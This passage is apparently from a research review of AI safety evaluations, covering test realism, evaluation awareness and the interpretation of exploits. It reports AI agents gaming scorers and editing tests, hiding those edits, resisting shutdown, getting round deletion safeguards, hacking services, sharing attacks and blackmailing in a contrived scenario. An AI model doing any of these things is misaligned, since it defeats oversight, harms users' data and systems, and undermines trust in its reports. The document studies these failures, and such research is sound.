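In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to improve Petri. In *critique refinement*, the evaluator drafts four versions of its next message or tool output. A second copy of the target model criticises each draft, the evaluator revises it twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The other method, *DISH* (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the target inside a real harness such as Claude Code and intercepts its requests.

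They measured success by the realism win rate. A copy of the target sees one test transcript and one real transcript, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it ranks the test as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. DISH was tried only on coding scenarios, so each method has its own baseline (all figures are percentages):

| Target | Petri, all scenarios | Critique refinement | Petri, coding scenarios | DISH |
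|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

The DISH gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding scenarios, combining DISH with a version of critique refinement worked best for every target.

Copies of the target model both choose the evaluator's actions and judge the result, so some of the gain from critique refinement may come from fitting those copies' preferences, much as an agent can fit a score it can see. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because stated suspicion of being tested also fell, and other models graded that.

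Most tests remained easy to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues also re-created 50 real Claude Code tasks, as the institute had done. The best single method had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, while the institute's result for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a win rate of 38%. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, though the two studies used different transcripts and prompts.

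After critique refinement, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The comparison can't isolate the effect of realism, so it doesn't show that the first three had been behaving better because they suspected a test. Critique refinement also made requests less blunt, reduced the pressure and built up harmful elements more gradually. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the original test, it overrode an order to stand down and alerted the regulator an hour before the company was due to file false data. In the more realistic version, nobody gave that order, no false filing was imminent and emissions were within the permit. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert.

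*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) kept the tasks more constant. It used five debugging scenarios with an impossible test and an instruction not to modify the tests. Petri's evaluator was given real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 exploited the tests.

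This is the most relevant result for software testbeds, but it does not rule out a sizeable effect. With 50 runs per condition, the experiment would miss a difference between 40% and 60% about half the time, even if all the runs were independent. The judge still identified the test in two-thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

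### What the measures miss

Counts of stated suspicion depend on which text researchers can read. After Habdank fixed the lunar habitat, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three of the agents' reports across 672 episodes, but they appeared in the reasoning of xAI's Grok 4.7 in 54 of 72 episodes before the attack began. Someone who read only the reports would have thought the fixes had worked. GPT-5.6 returned no reasoning, so the count for its reasoning is unknown rather than zero. Counts for different companies' models are also not directly comparable when one company supplies full reasoning and another supplies a summary.

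A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Heidari and colleagues looked for this in the internal activity of six open-weight models. They built a probe, a simple measurement of that activity, from prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator. The probe separated real chats from benchmark questions better than chance in every model, yet at least 93.9% of the models' answers contained no sign of awareness. Models were hardly more likely to state suspicion when the probe rated a prompt as test-like (the correlation stayed below 0.19).

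The probe may not have measured awareness, though. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes respond mostly to the structured format of benchmark questions. Real chats don't share that format with benchmark questions, so the format difference could explain part of Heidari and colleagues' result.

Another approach is to train a model to leave a mark whenever it recognises a test. In *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, the model marks its code with type hints, which are optional labels in Python. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a mark that also works outside coding. Researchers can then count how often the model recognises a test without saying so, but only for the model they have trained.

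Asking a model directly whether it is being tested can overstate its awareness, because the question can suggest the idea. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified Kissane and colleagues' real Claude Code sessions as tests. A "yes" therefore means little unless researchers know how often the model also says yes to real sessions. Comparing pairs of transcripts avoids this problem, but the result depends on which real transcripts researchers choose. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to recognise a test when asked as close to an upper bound.

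### Testing whether suspicion changes conduct

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The difference doesn't show that suspicion made it safer, because an obviously dangerous request could cause both suspicion and refusal.

Suppose half the tasks are blatant tests and half are subtle ones. On blatant tasks, an agent suspects a test 60% of the time and behaves unsafely 10% of the time. On subtle tasks, it suspects a test 10% of the time and behaves unsafely 50% of the time. Within each kind of task, suspicion doesn't change how it behaves. Overall, the agent still behaves unsafely in 16% of the runs where it suspects a test and 38% of the runs where it doesn't.

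Stopping rules can mislead in the same way. In AgentPressureBench, copying the answers usually ended the run, so agents that did this had fewer rounds in which to mention being tested.

One remedy is to assign a cue at random. Researchers could run the same tasks with realistic names in half the runs and placeholder names in the other half. If the placeholders raised suspicion from 10% to 50% of runs and lowered the exploit rate from 30% to 22%, the estimated effect of suspicion in the runs where the cue made the difference would be:

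(22 − 30) / (50 − 10) = −0.20, or 20 percentage points fewer exploits

This works only if the names affect conduct through suspicion alone. It also needs a measure of suspicion that doesn't miss many cases.

Researchers can also edit the agent's reasoning, adding or deleting a remark about being tested before the agent continues. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes two studies that did this. Schoen and colleagues found that the edits changed how often agents took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects in open-weight models.

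A third option is to steer the model by strengthening or weakening internal activity linked to test awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 system card in which weakening features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced stated awareness and increased misaligned behaviour. This is what we would expect if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. But these features may have other effects, and strong steering can damage a model's output, so such experiments need controls that steer unrelated features equally strongly.

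### What many rounds add

Even a small chance that an agent notices an inconsistency in each round could add up over a long run, as the chance of finding an exploit can.

The evidence so far doesn't clearly show that longer tests make agents more suspicious. In Habdank's habitat, Grok 4.7 referred to a simulation early in 54 episodes, and in 52 of them the first reference came in the opening shift, when the agent surveyed the plant. Among the *SayDo* episodes with hazardous tasks and visible reasoning, models voiced suspicion in 19% of the single-turn episodes and 6% of those where the model kept acting on new camera images. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that some much longer tests looked less realistic, but critique refinement made tests both longer and more realistic. What an agent sees when it first looks around the workspace may affect its suspicion more than the number of rounds does.

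When files persist between rounds, an agent's suspicion that it is being tested can persist too. Some agents on Cloos and colleagues' simulated island wrote notes about what the experiment might be testing. If an agent writes "this looks like a benchmark" in a file in round 2, it may read the remark in every later round, even when each round starts a fresh session. A count of the rounds in which the agent is suspicious would then count the same suspicion many times.

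Notes also make a good causal test possible. Researchers could save a workspace after round 5, make several hundred copies, and add a note to each. A random half would get a note saying that the task looks like a benchmark, and the other half would get an equally long note about something harmless. The control note is necessary because harmless notes alone raised exploit rates in *The Memory Trap*. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the exploit rate from 30% to 20% would require about 290 runs in each group, and researchers would need to repeat the experiment on other tasks. The experiment would measure the effect of a suspicion that the agent reads, which may differ from the effect of one it forms itself.

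## What the results show about strategic or unsafe conduct

Researchers who have counted the exploits, checked the labels and allowed for test awareness still have to decide what the count shows about the model. It could support any of four claims, which call for increasingly demanding evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the row above |
|---|---|
| The model can exploit a scorer | One confirmed exploit, even if the prompt asked for it |
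| It does so under these conditions | A rate over many runs in which nobody asked for an exploit, with a comparison condition |
| It would do so in ordinary use | How often real work offers the occasion, and evidence that the model behaves the same way there |
| It does so as part of a plan that it conceals | Signs that the model treated the act as unwanted, took steps that served only to hide it, and kept the same aim when circumstances changed |

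The studies described so far settle the claim about ability for many models and give rates for many sets of conditions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds results from cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which an agent has to find a hidden string by attacking a simulated system within stated limits. No model was prompted to cheat, but every model in the analysis sometimes went outside the limits or broke a rule. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, so its results support only the claim about conditions.

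### Evidence from ordinary use

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for misconduct outside tests. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. In some incidents, coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files, and important files were lost. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

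The 698 incidents make up about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because the search terms included words linked to scheming and people tend to post what surprises them. Nobody knows how many sessions were uneventful or how many incidents were never posted on X. The label "scheming-related" is also broad and can include an agent that openly acts against a user's wishes, so not all 698 incidents can be assumed to involve concealed plans.

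Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the topic probably doesn't explain the whole increase in incidents, but growing use of agents might.

OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol did something objectionable is based on the total number of coding tasks, which the X transcripts don't include. But the estimate covers only one company's staff, and an objectionable act may not involve an exploit or concealment.

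Incident counts can also exaggerate how many separate decisions agents made. AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 cases of agents acting outside the permitted scope. These cases came from 10 runs, and most were part of one sustained line of activity by a single Claude Mythos 5 agent. Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and that some prompts contained mistakes. Even so, some agents exceeded their instructions on tasks they could have completed as intended.

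### Other explanations for an exploit

An exploit can look strategic and have a simpler cause. Each of these explanations predicts a different response to a change in the testbed:

| Explanation | Change to the testbed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Tell the agent that the suspicious act can no longer raise the score, and make this true | The act remains as common as before |
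| Ambiguous instructions | State the rule and which instruction takes priority | The act disappears |
| Obedience to a pressing user | Keep the task and rules, but have the user say that an honest failure is more useful than a false pass | The act disappears |
| Habit learned in training | Compare the model before and after reward training, and change familiar file names and layouts | The act appears only after training and depends on the familiar cues |

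*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises a study of models playing chess against a strong program. The study counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move could just be a bad one. However, o3 also tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as poor chess.

Incompetence has become a less convincing general explanation as models have improved. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems stumbled on exploits by trial and error, while recent models often reason about how they will be graded and then carry out an exploit in several steps. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in simple board games, using repeated sampling to find which actions affected what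 the models did next. It attributes their exploits to a cost-benefit analysis. If that is right, the exploits are deliberate in a limited sense, but weighing costs and benefits doesn't require a hidden long-term aim.

Research on shutdown provides the clearest test of whether ambiguous instructions explain apparently unsafe conduct. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown command to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* recreated the situation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems and submit all its answers at the end, but partway through it learned that its next request would shut the machine down.

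The researchers counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance, and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

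Gemini also complied every time the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. The researchers conclude that unclear priorities explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. They class the danger as accidental, meaning that neither the user nor the model intends harm.

A commenter on the post objected that a model can understand that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and comply only because an explicit order outweighs that reasoning. The same reasoning could then lead to other harmful acts that nobody had thought to forbid. The objection is fair, because a ban that works shows that the model gives weight to the ban, but not that it had misunderstood the earlier instructions. Researchers could test for misunderstanding by giving the original prompt to fresh copies of the model and asking only whether the prompt permits the act. If nearly all of them say no and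 the agents do it anyway, ambiguity is a poor explanation.

Clearer instructions don't always eliminate shutdown resistance, either. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials and found that the wording and position of the instruction both affected how often models obeyed it. Surprisingly, they obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after one attempt to clarify the instruction, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

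**Obedience to user pressure.** Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers should first rule out that a model is following instructions. In one study of models hiding their abilities, the prompt told the model to answer certain questions wrongly, and it did. The user in AgentPressureBench gives less direct instructions, but demands a higher score in every round.

Agents in Gomez's study rarely mentioned their test edits in their final answers. They may have been hiding the edits, although an agent that exploits the scorer to please the user has no obvious reason to hide the exploit from that user. They may instead have seen nothing wrong with the edits and not thought to mention them. AISI's interviews with models suggest this second explanation. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, but those that acknowledged the act often described it as allowed.

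Researchers could test for concealment by varying the penalty for disclosure. They would tell the agent in half the runs that reporting a shortcut has no effect on its grade, and in the other half that it means a fail. An agent that reports its shortcuts only when there is no penalty is hiding them to protect its grade. If it reports them in neither condition, it may simply not regard them as worth reporting.

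A model rewarded for exploits during training may repeat them wherever a task looks similar. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that today's models mostly try to please the grader as an end in itself. *Steering RL Training* recommends studying exploits that models almost never use before training, because a model that uses an exploit without being trained to may only be confused by its instructions.

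A model can also form habits within a single run. *Why did my model do that?* traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier actions that the researchers had written for it. A multi-round testbed creates the same conditions when it keeps an exploit in the files or the conversation, which is another reason to rerun late rounds from code without the exploit.

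These explanations can all be true at once, and none of them makes an exploit harmless. But they weaken the inference that an agent that uses an exploit is concealing a plan. The best evidence for that inference comes from the original Hugging Face incident. According to METR, agents tried to make illegitimate answers look legitimate because they expected a grader to read their transcripts. That was planned concealment, although its apparent purpose was to pass the test.

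### Reproducing the Hugging Face incident

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the conduct behind the incident with publicly available models. They divided the conduct into four behaviours and built an environment for each, always with a task the agent could not complete properly. They ran each model 64 times in each environment, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

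| Behaviour | Task | How readily it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Writing improper files to a shared service | Fill in blood-test results from online files, without internet access | Easily |
| Asking other agents for help | Analyse a molecule whose data file is missing | Rarely, in all the models |
| Sharing ways to attack a system | Break into a local web service | Very differently from model to model |
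| Using a shared attack to reach outside systems | Attack a program that is missing | At very high rates |

GLM 5.2 tried to misuse the shared service in all 64 runs of the blood-test task, but left files there in only seven. The measured behaviour was leaving files, which was a by-product of these attempts and much rarer than the attempts.

The differences in sharing attacks seem to depend on how much attention a model paid to other agents. GLM 5.2 reasoned about them in 2% of runs, even after seeing clear signs that they existed. Its successor, GLM 5.3, reasoned about them in 92% of runs and often went on to share an attack.

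The environments differed from the original in several ways. They were simpler, which may have pushed agents towards the few options available. A program imitated the other agents, so only one real agent was present. For the help-request task, Slocum and colleagues planted notes implying that other agents had found similar files. They don't know what notes existed in the real incident, and they think the planted notes are the part of their version most likely to be inaccurate.

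On that task, some agents found a weakness in the sandbox service, downloaded the environment's source code and read how it would score them. They inferred that asking other agents for help would raise their score, although this was the misconduct under study. Slocum and colleagues excluded these runs from the rates. The exclusion was reasonable, because a request made to raise a score is different from one made to get help. But it also removed some of the agents most willing to leave their task, who may have been more likely than the rest to contact others.

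In 47 of 64 runs of the blood-test task, GLM 5.2 expressed concern in its written reasoning about fabricating data. It expressed concern about hacking in only two runs, and it went ahead with the hacking in both. Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign that the model isn't broadly unethical. It seems to have learned that inventing results is wrong without applying a similar standard to unauthorised access.

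Test awareness may partly explain the contrast. Agents often wrote that they might be in an evaluation, and they most often guessed that it tested whether they would fabricate an answer to an impossible task. That suspicion gives an agent a reason to mention fabrication but not hacking. Slocum and colleagues doubt that awareness is the main cause of the misconduct, noting that OpenAI's agents were also aware that they were in a known benchmark. The incident was itself a test that went wrong, so a reproduction with test-aware agents is more informative about other tests than about ordinary work.

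The agents didn't always conceal where their answers came from. In one transcript, an agent stated in its submission that the answer had come from Hugging Face. When the researchers asked it to reflect afterwards, it agreed that this was cheating.

### Reproducing an event and predicting one

A reproduction designed after the event shows that other models can produce the same behaviours, but not that anyone would have thought to test for them. Slocum and colleagues write that they succeeded "only because we knew what we were looking for", and that standard alignment tests don't measure most of these behaviours.

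The researchers then reduced the human guidance. A second copy of GLM 5.2 received a general description of each behaviour, with little or no information about the incident, and invented scenarios to elicit that behaviour from the first copy. It elicited all four behaviours, but getting the first copy to ask for help took far more attempts than the others. An 80% chance of at least one success takes 32 attempts if 5% of attempts succeed, and 322 if 0.5% do. Letting the system learn from earlier attempts reduced the computation needed for the rarest behaviour by a factor of 2.2.

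This is progress in finding rare behaviours, but the description still came from the incident. The success rate also depends on both the skill of the model that writes the scenarios and the tendency of the model under test to misbehave, so it doesn't measure the chance of misconduct in a fixed situation. A search that continues until it succeeds may also find many behaviours that never cause harm, which would make it a poor warning system even if it found every dangerous one.

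To properly test whether the search can predict incidents, researchers would have to fix a list of behaviours and an alarm threshold in advance, run the search on a new model, and compare the alarms with what the model did over the following months, counting both false alarms and missed incidents. They would also have to test the behaviours in sequence, because separate environments can't show how likely one agent's message is to set off the next agent's attack.

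### Do these tests exaggerate the danger or miss it?

Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute make the best-known case that such research exaggerates. They compare the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The field declined after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

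Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, and words such as "pretending" that imply intention. They also object to contrived scenarios, such as a widely reported experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee after the researchers had ruled out other ways to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model has to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. The model might also waver between the two, but nobody would consider that dangerous.

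The complaint about anecdotes applies less to software testbeds, where studies usually report rates over many runs and researchers can often check files or logs directly. The complaint about contrivance does apply to impossible tests and planted answers. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* likewise warns that conflicting instructions and accidental hints can produce interesting behaviour that is only an artefact of the environment.

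However, not all unsafe conduct occurred in scenarios written to provoke it. AISI once accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The warning against attributing intent too loosely still applies, because persistence at an impossible task would be enough to explain the agent's actions.

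Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that can scheme but has no propensity to do so poses less risk than one that has it, since a fully compliant model will do what people tell it. In the later Terminal-Bench study, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes opened the planted folder even when the prompt told it not to. An agent can do damage without having an agenda, so evidence that it isn't scheming doesn't show that it is safe to use.

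The opposite criticism is that tests miss dangerous conduct. Agents may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Most runs are also short and involve one agent, whereas the Hugging Face attack grew out of several days of contact between hundreds of agents. Prompts can also fail to elicit behaviour that agents are capable of. When Slocum and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate, requests for help became much more common. The low rate without that sentence was partly due to the prompt, and models trained to work in teams might behave more like the agents given that sentence.

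Cheating can also be hard to detect. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases, and the models often wrote no reasoning about the cheating.

Both criticisms can apply to the same testbed. An experiment with planted answers probably overstates how often an agent copies in real work, and it can't show what a thousand connected agents would do, however many runs it includes.

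### When a test finds no exploit

A clean result has to be weighed against the chance that the test would have caught an unsafe model. Let P be the probability, before the test, that a model is unsafe in some particular way, and d the probability that the test would reveal this if it were true. If a safe model never triggers the test, then after a clean result:

P(unsafe, given no exploit) = P(1 − d) / (1 − Pd)

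Suppose the probability that a model is unsafe, P, is 30% before testing. If the model is unsafe, there is a 60% chance that the test includes an opportunity for unsafe conduct, a 50% chance that the model then acts on it, and an 80% chance that the researchers notice. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance of detection, d, so a clean result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe only to about 25%. If d were 95%, a clean result would lower it to about 2%.

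Repeating a test gives a better estimate of how often the model misbehaves in it, but doesn't reveal misconduct that depends on a situation the test leaves out or an exploit the scorer can't detect. Google DeepMind found no non-compliance in 1,000 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate in that environment with those instructions. The researchers say that shutdown resistance could return in a modified version of the environment.

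If an agent does something in one run out of 1,000, a test of 64 runs will probably miss it, but a company that launches 10,000 such agents should expect about ten cases. In the Hugging Face reproduction, agents seldom asked each other for help but very often used an attack that was already on the message board. In a connected group, a few agents asking for help may be enough to start many others using an attack.

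Researchers can make a finding of no misbehaviour more informative by testing how reliably their labellers catch it. They could include agents known to misbehave, such as the ones Hu and colleagues trained to fool test programs, without telling the people who label the runs. If the labellers caught only two of ten such agents, finding no misbehaviour in an ordinary model would mean little. Catching all ten would be more reassuring, although a model that hides its exploits may be harder to catch than one trained to produce a known kind of exploit.
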